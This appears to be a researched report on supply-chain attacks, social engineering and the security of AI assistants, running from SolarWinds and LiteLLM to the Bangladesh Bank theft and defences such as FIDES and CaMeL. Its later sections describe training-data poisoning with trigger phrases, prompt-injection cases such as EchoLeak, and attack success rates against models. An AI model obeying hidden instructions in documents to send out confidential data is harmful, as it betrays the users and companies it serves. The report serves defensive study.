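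The best-known case is SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion software helps large organisations monitor their networks. In 2020 attackers inserted hidden code into Orion updates while SolarWinds was building them. The US government later identified the attackers as Russia's foreign intelligence service. SolarWinds signed the updates as usual, so they passed customers' signature checks, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. The attackers then went further into the networks of about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies. The updates had been in circulation for about nine months when FireEye, a security company that used Orion, found the hidden code while investigating a theft of its own tools.

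### A chat agent with access to customer records

Drift is an AI chat agent that businesses put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many of these businesses connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. The connection uses a token, a string of characters that lets one program into another without a password. Anyone who holds the token gets the access that the business meant to give Drift.

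Salesloft, the sales software company that owns Drift, hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate a break-in. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the intruder got into the company's account on the code-hosting site GitHub between March and June 2025, then reached Drift's cloud systems and took the customers' tokens. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, found that the intruder used these tokens to export large amounts of Salesforce data between 8 and 18 August, then searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. Because the tokens were valid, the theft did not depend on a flaw in Salesforce's core platform.

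Google estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected (The Hacker News, *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI*, 2025). One of them, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, reported that the intruder first logged in to its Salesforce account on 12 August, explored it for several days, and on 17 August copied the text of its customer support cases in just over three minutes. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August but did not notify Cloudflare until 23 August (Cloudflare, 2025).

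Some of Cloudflare's customers had pasted credentials into their support requests. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all, although it saw no sign of misuse. It also disconnected every outside service from Salesforce and issued new credentials before reconnecting them. Salesloft took Drift offline from 5 to 16 September. The documented harm is therefore mostly labour and disruption, and it does not include any later attacks that used the stolen data.

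Drift mattered in the theft because it held tokens for hundreds of companies' records; its language model played no part. An assistant that connects to more systems makes its supplier a more rewarding target. A valid token also does not prove that a connection is genuine, though users tend to assume it does. Salesloft told its partners that genuine Drift connections come only from a published set of internet addresses, so a customer who had enforced that list would have blocked a stolen token used from any other address.

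### An AI package that stole its users' keys

LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets developers reach models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others through one interface. Companies that run it often store their keys for all these services in one place. Attackers published malicious versions of it twice in 2026.

In the first attack, on 24 March, the attackers placed two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index from which developers download Python packages. The versions stayed there for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). LiteLLM believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a scanner it used to check its own software for security problems.

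FutureSearch (2026), a company that used the package, was the first to report the attack to PyPI. Someone using the project owner's account closed a public warning on GitHub as "not planned", and hundreds of bots flooded it with spam. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers had very likely taken over the author's accounts. A user who checked the project's official page would have found the warning closed. Similarly, the Singapore bank's enquiries to a head office went to the branch where the fraud began.

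Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the second attack to May, when the company accidentally published the master key to one of its internal tools. Staff soon noticed and removed the file containing it, but never cancelled the key. On 10 October an attacker used the key to steal a token belonging to the owner of the project's GitHub account, and then the tokens of two engineers.

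Normally, one engineer had to start a release and a special account, locked to a device in LiteLLM's office, had to approve it. The company had relaxed this rule that week to get fixes out faster, letting any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. Wang adds that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that LiteLLM's official release system then built and signed the malicious version.

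The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that the malicious version appeared on PyPI at 11:39 UTC on 21 October. A researcher at the security company Upwind reported it at 12:06, and PyPI blocked it at 13:23. LiteLLM needed another hour to remove the copies it had published elsewhere, partly because it had to wake the people with access.

The package was downloaded about 49,000 times, according to figures from the security company Wiz reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). If the downloads were spread evenly over time, about 36,000 of them came after the researcher's report. The number of victims is probably much lower, because one company's automated systems can download the same package many times.

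Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing which AI models could be reached with stolen Amazon cloud credentials. Criminals use stolen cloud accounts to run AI services at the owner's expense. LiteLLM told everyone who had installed the version on an internet-connected computer to replace every password and key that the computer could reach. By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach, so the financial cost was still unknown.

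### How much poisoned training data it takes

An attacker can also try to make an AI model give false answers by corrupting its training data, which researchers call training-data poisoning. Developers train language models on text from across the web, where anyone can publish, so an attacker can plant false documents for them to collect. Users know who developed a model, but they seldom know who wrote the documents it was trained on.

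The SolarWinds, Drift and LiteLLM attacks harmed or exposed real customers, but the best-known evidence on poisoning comes from laboratories, where researchers corrupt models they have trained themselves. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced small parts of The Pile, a public collection of text that developers have used to train language models, with AI-written articles containing medical misinformation.

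In one test, researchers replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens (words or parts of words), or 0.001%, with false claims about vaccines. The roughly 2,000 articles this required cost about US$5 to generate. The resulting model produced 4.8% more harmful content than one trained on the original data. Poisoned models still matched clean ones on standard medical tests, so a hospital could not have detected the poisoning by comparing test scores.

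The researchers also tested software to catch the false statements by comparing the models' answers with a database of established medical relationships, such as which drugs treat which diseases. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, though about a fifth of what it flagged was harmless. The method can work even when nobody knows which training documents were false, because the database provides separate evidence, but it can't check claims about relationships the database doesn't cover.

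In *A small number of samples can poison LLMs of any size* (2025), Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether corrupting a larger model takes more poisoned training data. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns), and added documents designed to make a model write gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase.

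About 250 poisoned documents were enough for every model size, while 100 were not reliably enough. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, so the poisoned documents made up a far smaller share of its training data, only 0.00016%. If an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, as many people had assumed, an attack that took 250 documents on the smallest model would have taken more than 5,000 on the largest.

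The two experiments measured different kinds of harm. The trigger phrase was rare in ordinary text, so little else in the training data trained the model to respond to it differently. The data contains a great deal of accurate writing about vaccines, which may be why false claims about them had only a modest effect. Those claims are more worrying than gibberish, because any user who asks about vaccines could receive them, while gibberish is easy to notice and does little damage.

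Both teams put the poison directly into the training data. They did not test whether an attacker could get enough documents past a developer's filters, or whether the effects would survive the further training that commercial models receive. Their largest models were also much smaller than today's leading systems. The results show that a small amount of poison can be enough to affect a model once it is in the data, but not that anyone has poisoned a commercial model in this way.

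A successful attack on a model's training data would be harder to undo than the attack on LiteLLM. A company can delete a malicious package or remove a false document from the index that an assistant searches. If a model has been trained on poisoned documents, the developer may have to find them all and train the model again.

### What signatures, inventories and provenance records would have caught

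Besides signatures, organisations use two kinds of record to control what enters their software. A component inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists the packages in a product and their versions. A provenance record describes where the source code came from and which system built the software.

| Attack | Signature | Component inventory | Provenance record |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | No: the company signed the code | Only after the warning, by showing who had the affected version | Probably not: the company's own system built the update |
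| Drift | No: the intruder used valid tokens and released no software | No, though a list of connected services would have sped up the response | No |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | No: the official system signed the release | Only after the warning | Possibly: the code came from the wrong place |
| Poisoned training data | No: a signature can identify a publisher but not a false claim | No, though it could show which models used a dataset | Only if it led someone to doubt a document's origin |

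Provenance records seem most likely to have helped in the LiteLLM case. The attacker had changed the release system so that it took code from a lookalike account called Berri-AI instead of the real BerriAI. Software that compared the recorded origin with the expected name would have caught the added hyphen, which a person could easily overlook. This would have worked only if the record was accurate and the comparison ran outside LiteLLM's GitHub account, because the attacker could have switched off a check inside the account.

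Provenance records would have been less useful against the SolarWinds attack, because the attackers interfered during the build. A record from the company's build system could have listed the right source code and the right machine even though the update had been tampered with. Rebuilding the update from the same source on a separate machine and comparing the two files would have provided an independent check. This requires a build that produces identical files every time, which many projects cannot guarantee.

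An inventory helps most after someone has reported an attack. On the morning of 21 October, LiteLLM version 1.107.0 looked like a normal release, so listing it would not have stopped a company from installing it. By the afternoon, a company with a good inventory could have quickly found every affected computer, including those where another program had installed LiteLLM as a component. Finding them all mattered because the malicious code ran whenever Python started, even if nobody used LiteLLM.

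Customers who used LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made copy of the program and its components, were safe in March because the image specified the exact version of each component and so never picked up the malicious ones. In October the attack reached the official images too, including the one labelled "latest", so a customer who had switched to that image after March for safety would have received the malicious version. Waiting a day before installing new releases would have avoided both attacks, but it also delays urgent security fixes, and it would not have helped against code that stayed hidden for months, as it did at SolarWinds.

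Systems that protect the publishing process can have flaws too. Trusted Publishing lets a package registry accept releases from an approved automated system, so developers don't need to store a long-lived password that someone could steal. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) describes a weakness in the version used by npm, the main JavaScript registry. The 1,500 in the title is the number of packages attackers could have targeted, not the number they changed.

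### Weaknesses in the cryptography itself

In the SolarWinds and LiteLLM attacks, the signatures were valid because the attackers controlled what the supplier signed. A signature scheme can also fail if its mathematics is so weak that an attacker can work out the private key from the public one, or forge a signature in some other way. The attacker could then sign malicious software in the supplier's name without breaking into the supplier.

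AI models have begun to find weaknesses of this kind. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that outsiders can easily verify the result by running the attack on a weaker version of HAWK and watching it recover keys and sign messages of their choice. The finding did not affect any system in use.

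On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not publish their methods or name an algorithm. They said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency. Both plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

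Cryptography both keeps messages secret and authenticates them, and Anthropic and OpenAI did not say whether the weaknesses their models found affect secrecy, authentication or both. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes, for example, that the announcement does not specify whether the mathematics behind Bitcoin's signatures is affected. The announcement therefore gives a bank no reason to reject the signed messages it receives today, but no assurance that the scheme behind them is sound.

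On 2 December three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. But in a separate notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Both statements could be accurate if the weaknesses are hard to exploit but matter a great deal to an agency with well-resourced opponents.

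If a widely used signature scheme turned out to be breakable, older documents would be in doubt as well as new ones. A forger could sign a contract today and date it 2019, and the signature would look as valid as a real one. An archived copy or a trusted timestamp from before the weakness became known could still show that a document was genuine, provided the timestamp did not depend on the same scheme.

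Organisations that check signatures will have to replace the affected algorithms in their software. The replacement may arrive as an update signed with an old algorithm, so they have good reason to switch before anyone can forge such signatures. Post-quantum algorithms would not have stopped the attacks on SolarWinds or LiteLLM, however, because a supplier's release system can put a valid post-quantum signature on malicious code.

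## Social engineering through authenticated channels

An attacker who can persuade someone to act on a false request, a technique called social engineering, doesn't need to tamper with software. It is especially effective when the request arrives through a channel the recipient trusts, because every check on the channel succeeds. In two cases from before current AI, people and automated systems acted on the same false message.

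### The Bangladesh Bank theft

In February 2016 thieves ordered the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to pay out US$951 million from the account of Bangladesh's central bank. According to the US Department of Justice, they had used deceptive emails to get into the Bangladeshi bank's network and, from there, into its Swift terminals. The false orders therefore came from the bank's real Swift system, and the New York Fed's *Statement on Media Reports About Bangladesh* (2016) called them "fully authenticated".

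The Fed at first rejected all 35 orders because they lacked details that Swift's format requires (Bentley, 2016, *The New York Fed Came This Close to Stopping the $81 Million*). The thieves corrected the format and resent the orders the same day. This time the Fed paid five of them, worth US$101 million.

The orders looked nothing like the bank's usual ones. Das and Spicer, who investigated the theft for Reuters, found that Bangladesh Bank had sent the Fed 285 payment instructions in the previous eight months, fewer than two per working day, and none to an individual. Now it appeared to request 35 payments in a day, mostly to individuals. But the Fed usually didn't look for unusual patterns until the day after a payment request. The steps it takes after Swift authentication protect it from paying someone under US sanctions. In a letter quoted by The Daily Star, the Fed explained that these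 steps are "not designed to protect our customers from an unauthorised transfer".

A sanctions review nevertheless saved most of the money, because the Fed held back the other 30 orders, worth US$850 million. According to Das and Spicer, the word that caused most alarm was "Jupiter", part of a Philippine bank's address and also the name of an oil tanker under sanctions. This lucky check was also unreliable, since the Fed had already paid four orders containing the same word. A misspelling of "foundation" led to the reversal of a US$20 million payment to Sri Lanka. The remaining US$81 million went to four accounts in the Philippines.

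The Fed sent Bangladesh Bank questions about the orders over Swift, but the thieves had sabotaged the bank's system so that staff did not see the questions.

| New York time | Dhaka time | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, 9:55 a.m. | Thursday, 8:55 p.m. | The first false order arrives |
| Thursday, nearly 5 p.m. | Friday, nearly 4 a.m. | The Fed asks about 12 of the orders over Swift |
| Thursday, 11:30 p.m. | Friday, 10:30 a.m. | The duty officer finds no printed messages and assumes the printer is broken |
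| Saturday, 1:30 a.m. | Saturday, 12:30 p.m. | Staff print the messages and discover the theft |
| Monday, about 1 a.m. | Monday, about noon | The bank restores its Swift system and tells the Fed that the orders are fake |
| Monday evening | Tuesday morning | The Fed says it has alerted the banks that handled the payments |

On the Saturday, Bangladesh Bank staff also tried email, telephone and fax, using contact details from the Fed's website. Nobody answered, because the Fed monitored those contacts only on weekdays. According to The Daily Star's *How millions from the Bangladesh Bank heist disappeared*, the thieves' associates withdrew US$22.7 million on the Friday, but the rest stayed at the Philippine bank over the weekend. A working emergency number might therefore have saved up to US$58 million.

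After the theft, the Fed had to telephone one of two or three named Bangladesh Bank officials, whose voice samples it held, before making a payment. In August 2016, Fortune's *NY Fed and Bangladesh's Central Bank Are Scaling Back Cybersecurity Measures* reported that the two banks had agreed to drop the calls, which the Fed disliked because they delayed genuine transfers. The complaint is understandable, since Dhaka's offices are closed for most of New York's working day, but the Fed could have called only about unusual orders. A rule requiring a call before any payment to an individual would have delayed none of the 285 earlier instructions and covered all four payments to the Philippines.

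### A false headline from a real account

On 23 April 2013 attackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, after sending its staff deceptive emails. Shortly after 1 p.m. in New York, they posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Within about three minutes the Dow Jones index fell by roughly 1%, and the companies in the S&P 500 index briefly lost about US$136 billion in value.

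AP staff quickly announced that someone had hacked the account, and the White House confirmed that the president was unhurt. Prices recovered within minutes. The US$136 billion was a temporary fall in value, not a theft, although anyone who sold at the bottom lost money.

Some trading programs scan news for words such as "explosion" and sell before a person could finish reading the sentence. Their share of the selling is uncertain because people also sold, as did programs that reacted only to the falling prices. These last programs used an accurate price feed, but for a few minutes the prices reflected a false report. A program that waited for the story to appear on AP's own news wire would not have sold, but it would have been slower than its competitors whenever the news was true.

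### Faces and voices as credentials

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the firm's chief financial officer and proposed a secret transaction. The employee suspected a scam, but then joined a video call with what looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. All of them were deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real people. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, about US$25 million, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

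The fraudsters did not need to break into Arup's systems. The video service worked normally but did not establish who was on the call, so the employee relied on faces and voices to identify the other participants. Both used to be hard to fake. The New York Fed had also relied on voices when it collected samples from Bangladesh. Calling a number from its own records still gives a bank some protection against an imitated voice, because the fraudster would also have to answer that phone.

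### The Binance theft

Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, lost about US$6.3 billion on 29 October 2026 to thieves who deceived its staff and misused the exchange's own AI software.

The Binance hack began in June, when an engineer on the company's wallet team, which develops the systems that hold its cryptocurrency, downloaded a developer tool that attackers had tampered with. Binance found the infection, replaced his computer and reset his credentials. But according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), the attackers had already learned what his job was and who his colleagues were.

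In September someone posing as a project director contacted a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. The company did not exist, but the engineer went through several interviews, including a video call with its supposed chief executive. He then downloaded a coding test that contained malware. The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) reports that on 20 October the attackers used his computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems.

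Nine days later they used one developer's computer and the other's stolen credentials to run a malicious script. Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft*, explains that the script used an internal service that signs transfers from Binance's wallets. Binance said in its *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, that it had found no evidence that anyone had stolen a wallet's private key. The attackers apparently did not need one, because they could get Binance's own systems to approve their transfers.

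The first transfers took 233 million units of the currency XRP from five wallets in four minutes. Binance received an internal alert about large transfers and suspended withdrawals, but that did not stop all of the theft. Staff had to devise new procedures for revoking the attackers' permissions, and the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first. Binance and other companies froze about US$2.85 billion of the stolen assets, which left roughly US$3.5 billion missing. Binance promised to cover its customers' losses. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

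### How much the AI mattered

*Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that Changpeng Zhao, Binance's founder, responded to the theft by saying that AI is "making hacking so much easier". Zhao has an interest in this explanation because it makes the theft look less like a failure of the company's security. The day before Binance published its findings, Roberts wrote in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack* (2026) that there was no evidence of AI agents carrying out the attack. But he thought its speed, and the spread of the money across thousands of wallets, suggested that the thieves had at least used AI to improve their methods.

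Speed is weak evidence, however. Greig cites the security firm Elliptic's estimate that the thieves moved money to a new wallet every 25 seconds, which an ordinary script can easily do.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, took the opposite view in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. "The new thing here is not that the attacker had AI," he said. "It is that the victim did." He argued that the tampered tool, false recruiter, malicious file and stolen credentials were all classic methods that did not require a model. His company sells software that detects suspicious activity on video calls, so he also has a commercial interest in how people understand the theft.

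Segal's account fits the published facts better, but those facts leave the main question open. Binance listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques without explaining what the tool did. The attackers may have deceived its model, or they may have just used the access Binance had given the tool. In the second case, the tool's role would resemble that of the Drift chat agent, whose tokens gave intruders access to hundreds of companies' records. The attackers may also have used AI at stages that left no trace, such as writing messages to the engineer.

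Segal also pointed out that the disguise discouraged victims from reporting the attack, because an employee who reports a suspicious coding test has to admit to having looked for another job, perhaps on a company laptop. He recommended that companies promise in advance not to punish employees who make such reports. He did not know whether this had happened at Binance.

### Why an AI assistant adds a target

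Attackers can also use prompt injection to deceive AI assistants that read mail and documents. The Korean lawyer 이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까* gives the example of an assistant summarising a business partner's document. The document contains a hidden instruction to send the customer list to an outside address, and the assistant mistakes this for part of its job.

The mistake is possible because a language model receives the company's rules, the employee's question and the partner's document as text in a single input. Developers train models to give more weight to the rules and the question, but this is a learned tendency that unusual wording can defeat. Some system designs separate data from instructions more strictly.

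If an attacker takes over a supplier's mailbox, the attacker's messages pass the company's sender checks, just as the false payment orders from Bangladesh Bank passed Swift's. The mail system may then add the messages to the collection that the company's AI assistant searches. The supplier's name can also lead the assistant to give the text more weight, because models tend to favour sources that appear authoritative.

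In 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security demonstrated EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's emails and files. An outsider could email an employee an ordinary-looking message containing instructions for Copilot. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, it could retrieve the email along with confidential material and pass some of that material to the outsider. The employee did not have to click on anything or even open the email. Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers before the researchers published it, and said it knew of no affected customers.

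The harm from an injected instruction depends on what the assistant can do. In an assistant that only writes summaries, the instruction can cause a false summary, which a reader might notice. If the assistant can also send email or change payment details, the same instruction can cause a loss before anyone reads the output.

Models have become better at resisting prompt injection, but a determined attacker can try many times. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published results from a test that the security company Gray Swan built from particularly strong attacks. The attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 about 5% of the time with one attempt, 34% with ten and 63% with a hundred, and competing models did worse. Newer models have since replaced all of them, so these figures may be out of date.

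If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. The lower figure of 63% suggests that the model consistently resisted some kinds of attack and was vulnerable to others. A company can't infer its risk from the single-attempt rate, because an attacker who finds a vulnerable case can use it repeatedly.

### What people and machines notice

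People judge a request partly by who seems to be making it. The Arup employee distrusted a written message but believed people who looked familiar, and seeing what looked like several colleagues probably made the request seem normal. Rank and urgency add pressure, because an employee who delays a genuine order from the finance chief may have to explain why. People can also notice when a request is out of character, as the Arup employee did at first.

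Older automated systems use much narrower cues. The Fed's software checked format, authentication and names on a sanctions list. Those checks would not flag a correctly formatted order just because it was the customer's first payment to an individual in months. Software can compare an order with past payments more reliably than a tired clerk can, but only if someone has given it the payment history and programmed it to check.

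A language model responds to wording and context. It doesn't fear a superior, and a deepfake face has no effect on an assistant that reads only text. But a model can follow an instruction in a document that a human reader would never see, or would immediately recognise as absurd. It may also miss what is odd about a plausible request, such as one to change a supplier's bank details, if it knows nothing about the supplier's past behaviour.

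People and models also differ in how they respond to repeated attempts. An employee who has spotted three false invoices will probably examine the fourth more carefully and warn her colleagues, but an assistant often starts each task with no memory of the last one. Many companies use the same model, so an attack that works at one may work at others.

Some deceptions are hard for either kind of victim to notice. Segal observes that coding interviews normally involve running unfamiliar code, so the request that harmed Binance was one a real employer might have made. He recommends running such code on a disposable virtual machine, a temporary simulated computer separate from the engineer's own, which limits the damage even if the engineer suspects nothing.

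### Why a call back works for both

A call back means confirming a request through a separate channel before acting on it. It protects both people and machines because neither has to spot the deception. The Fed's clerks did not have to recognise a false order if they could reach an official in Dhaka who knew the bank had not sent it. Similarly, an instruction hidden in an invoice may lead an assistant to change a supplier's bank details, but it can't make the real supplier confirm the change by telephone.

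The channel used to check a request has to be truly separate from the one that carried it. The Fed sent its questions over Swift to a system that the thieves had sabotaged. A telephone number in the suspicious message is also unsafe, since the fraudster may have supplied it. For the same reason, an AI assistant that has read the message should not choose the number. The number should come from records that existed before the request, and someone has to be available to answer the call.

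Call-backs are much less useful with strangers. Binance's engineer had no earlier record of the company that seemed to be recruiting him, and a fraudster who invents a company can also set up a phone number for it. Call-backs also take time that a trader reacting to news does not have, although checking a second news source can serve a similar purpose.

The call must also reach the right person. If a bank had called the Arup employee to confirm the 15 transfers, the employee would honestly have said they were genuine. Only a call to the real finance chief, whose authority the request depended on, would have exposed the fraud.

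## Where to place checks

A call back happens just before an action, at the last point where anyone can stop a mistake. An organisation can also check earlier, when data enters its systems, when the AI system transforms the data, or when someone reads the output. Different evidence is available at each point, so each is suited to catching different errors.

| Place | Errors a check can find there | Errors it misses | Main cost |
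|---|---|---|---|
| Data enters | False, altered or outdated records | Everything the AI system gets wrong later | Outside evidence about the records, gathered again as they age |
| AI transforms the data | Wrong records, misstatements, actions that outside text has prompted | Records that were already wrong | Software, and legitimate tasks that it blocks |
| Someone reads the output | Anything the reader's evidence contradicts | Errors that the output shares with that evidence | Staff time for every output |
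| Before an action | Anything that matters to this action, given independent evidence | Errors in outputs that lead to no recognised action | Delay, and someone available to confirm |

In the lender example, an entry check would compare records in the register with documents from the companies before the assistant uses the records. One checked record can support many answers, which keeps the checking work per answer low. But nobody knows at that stage which questions the record will be used to answer, so the check cannot establish that it is suitable for them.

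Software can check the transformation by comparing the name in the answer with the name in the record, and the company number in the record with the one in the question. This takes a fraction of a second. Free text is harder to check, because an explanation of a payment code has no field to match. A second model can compare the explanation with the code's official meaning, but it will also make mistakes.

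A person who reads the output may notice problems that no programmer anticipated, but she will also miss many, as the experiments on automation bias found. Just before an action, she knows what the output will be used for, so she can ask whether this director can sign this loan today. That check never happens if a wrong answer leads to no action and only shapes someone's opinion of a company.

### What each check does to the 101 errors

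Of the lender's 1,000 answers, 101 were wrong. False records caused 5 of these, outdated records 20, retrieval errors 29 and misstatements 47. Suppose each check finds 80% of the errors it covers and someone corrects them.

| Check | Arithmetic | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 + 20 + 29 + 47 | 101 |
| Entry: false records only | 101 − 0.8 × 5 | 97 |
| Entry: false and outdated records | 101 − 0.8 × 25 | 81 |
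| Transformation: misstatements only | 101 − 0.8 × 47 | 63 |
| Output, against the same register | 25 + 0.2 × 76 | 40 |
| Output, against independent evidence | 0.2 × 101 | 20 |

The two entry figures are slightly too low because the assistant can still get an answer wrong after someone has corrected the record. Accounting for this raises them to about 98 and 83.

An output check that consults the same register leaves twice as many errors as an independent one, because it cannot find the 25 that come from the register. Adding an entry check for false and outdated records reduces those 25 to about 5. A fifth of the assistant's roughly 78 errors also remain, for a total of about 21. Two limited checks can therefore do as well as one independent check if they cover different errors.

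An entry check for false and outdated records catches more errors than an output check against the same register when records fail more often than the assistant does, assuming both checks catch the same share of the errors they can detect. In the main example, records fail 2.5% of the time and the assistant fails on 7.85% of the rest, so the output check catches more.

Among companies in trouble, where only 80% of records are current, the register causes 204 errors and the assistant 62. The same-register output check leaves all 204 register errors and 20% of the assistant's, or about 216 in total. The entry check leaves 41 record errors and about 75 from the assistant, or 116 in total, so the ranking reverses. It also reverses for the assistant that retrieves and states records correctly 99.9% of the time, where the output check leaves 25 errors and the entry check leaves 7.

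An independent output check still leaves the fewest errors in both cases (53 and 5), but it may take more time for each error it removes. Suppose that checking one item against independent evidence takes six minutes. Checking all 1,000 answers then takes 6,000 minutes and removes 81 errors, or 74 minutes per error. Checking the records instead takes about 33 minutes per error if each record supports ten answers, because the lender has only 100 records to check, but more than 300 minutes per error if each record supports just one answer.

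Checks also raise false alarms. If a check wrongly flags 5% of the 899 correct answers, staff have to investigate those 45 answers as well as the 81 real errors.

The total number of errors can also obscure which ones matter most. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 answers lead to a loan, and that these are as reliable as the rest. About 5 are wrong, and a telephone call before each loan catches 4 of them. That leaves 97 errors among all the answers, no fewer than with the entry check for false records. But the calls take only 300 minutes and stop four loans from going ahead based on a wrong name.

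### Biba's rule: no better than the least trusted input

Organisations can also limit how they use doubtful data without knowing whether it is wrong. In the 1970s Kenneth Biba, of the American research organisation MITRE, worked out rules to stop unreliable data from corrupting important data. Purdue University's lecture notes *Integrity* describe several versions, all of which give each program and file an integrity level that reflects how much the organisation trusts it.

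Under the version called the low-water mark, a program starts at a certain level and may read anything. When it reads an item with a lower level, its own level falls to match. It may write only to files at or below its current level. An output therefore ranks no higher than the least trusted input:

level of output = lowest of (level of input 1, level of input 2, ...)

Suppose a lender assigns level 3 to the official register, 2 to a company's website and 1 to unsolicited email. If an assistant draws on all three, its answer gets level 1, the lowest of the three levels, even if it cites the register prominently. If the loan approval file requires level 3, the software does not store the answer there.

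The rule sets an upper limit and does not estimate accuracy. In the lender's four-step chain, the least reliable step succeeds 95% of the time, but errors accumulate, so only 89.9% of the answers are right. As Purdue University notes, the rule also assumes that programs introduce no low-integrity information. That may be reasonable for software that copies a field from one file to another, but a language model can read a level 3 record and write something false. An organisation can allow for this by treating the model as another input, with a level based on its measured faithfulness.

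Another of Biba's versions, the ring policy, lets a program read anything and keep its integrity level, on the assumption that it handles poor inputs correctly. An organisation that lets its assistant read email and then files the assistant's answers as official records is in effect using this policy, though it may never have tested whether the assistant handles poor inputs correctly.

The low-water mark has a practical drawback too. A program's level can fall but never rise, so reading a single email can shut it out of files it needs for the rest of its work.

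### Tracking origin through an AI agent

Newer designs try to keep this protection without the lockout. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present one called FIDES, which works as follows:

1. Software labels each item that a tool returns as trusted or untrusted, and records who may read it.
2. When the agent combines items, the result takes the stricter label. It is untrusted if any input was, and only people who could read every input may read it.
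3. If an untrusted item would lower the label of the conversation, the software stores the item and shows the planning model only a name for it, such as "email 1".
4. The planning model can pass the stored item to a tool, or ask a separate model with no tools to read it. The reply goes into storage with the same label.
5. Before any consequential action, such as a payment, fixed software checks the labels and blocks the action if untrusted material influenced the decision to take it.

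Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague. The planning model arranges the whole job without reading the emails, so a hidden instruction in one of them cannot change the recipient. The labels protect the content less than the choice of action because, as Costa and colleagues acknowledge, the instruction could still make the separate model write an empty summary.

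The planning model sometimes needs to know what the emails contain, such as whether one of them requests a meeting. FIDES can restrict the separate model's reply to yes or no. A policy can then let the planning model see that reply, because a yes or no cannot contain an attacker's instructions.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with planted attacks. The attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES with the final label check switched off, and never with the check on. FIDES also reduced the number of tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack.

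| Kind of task | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and files | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack messages | 93% | 20% | 48% |

Many of the banking failures were intended. The tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as making a payment, and FIDES is designed to block that. But companies also pay invoices this way. Other failures happened because the model confused the names of stored items, which a better model does less often. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

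CaMeL, another design from 2025, is stricter. The planning model receives only the user's request and writes a complete program for the task before any outside data arrives. A separate model reads the data, and the software that runs the program tracks where each value came from. The data can determine which of the program's branches runs, but it cannot add a step.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL, which one of them had helped design, on teams of agents with five different models. On average, CaMeL cut the success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. On a separate set of professional tasks without attacks, completion fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

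The security gain also depended on the model. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that stronger attacks than those tested might still succeed against GPT-5.5.

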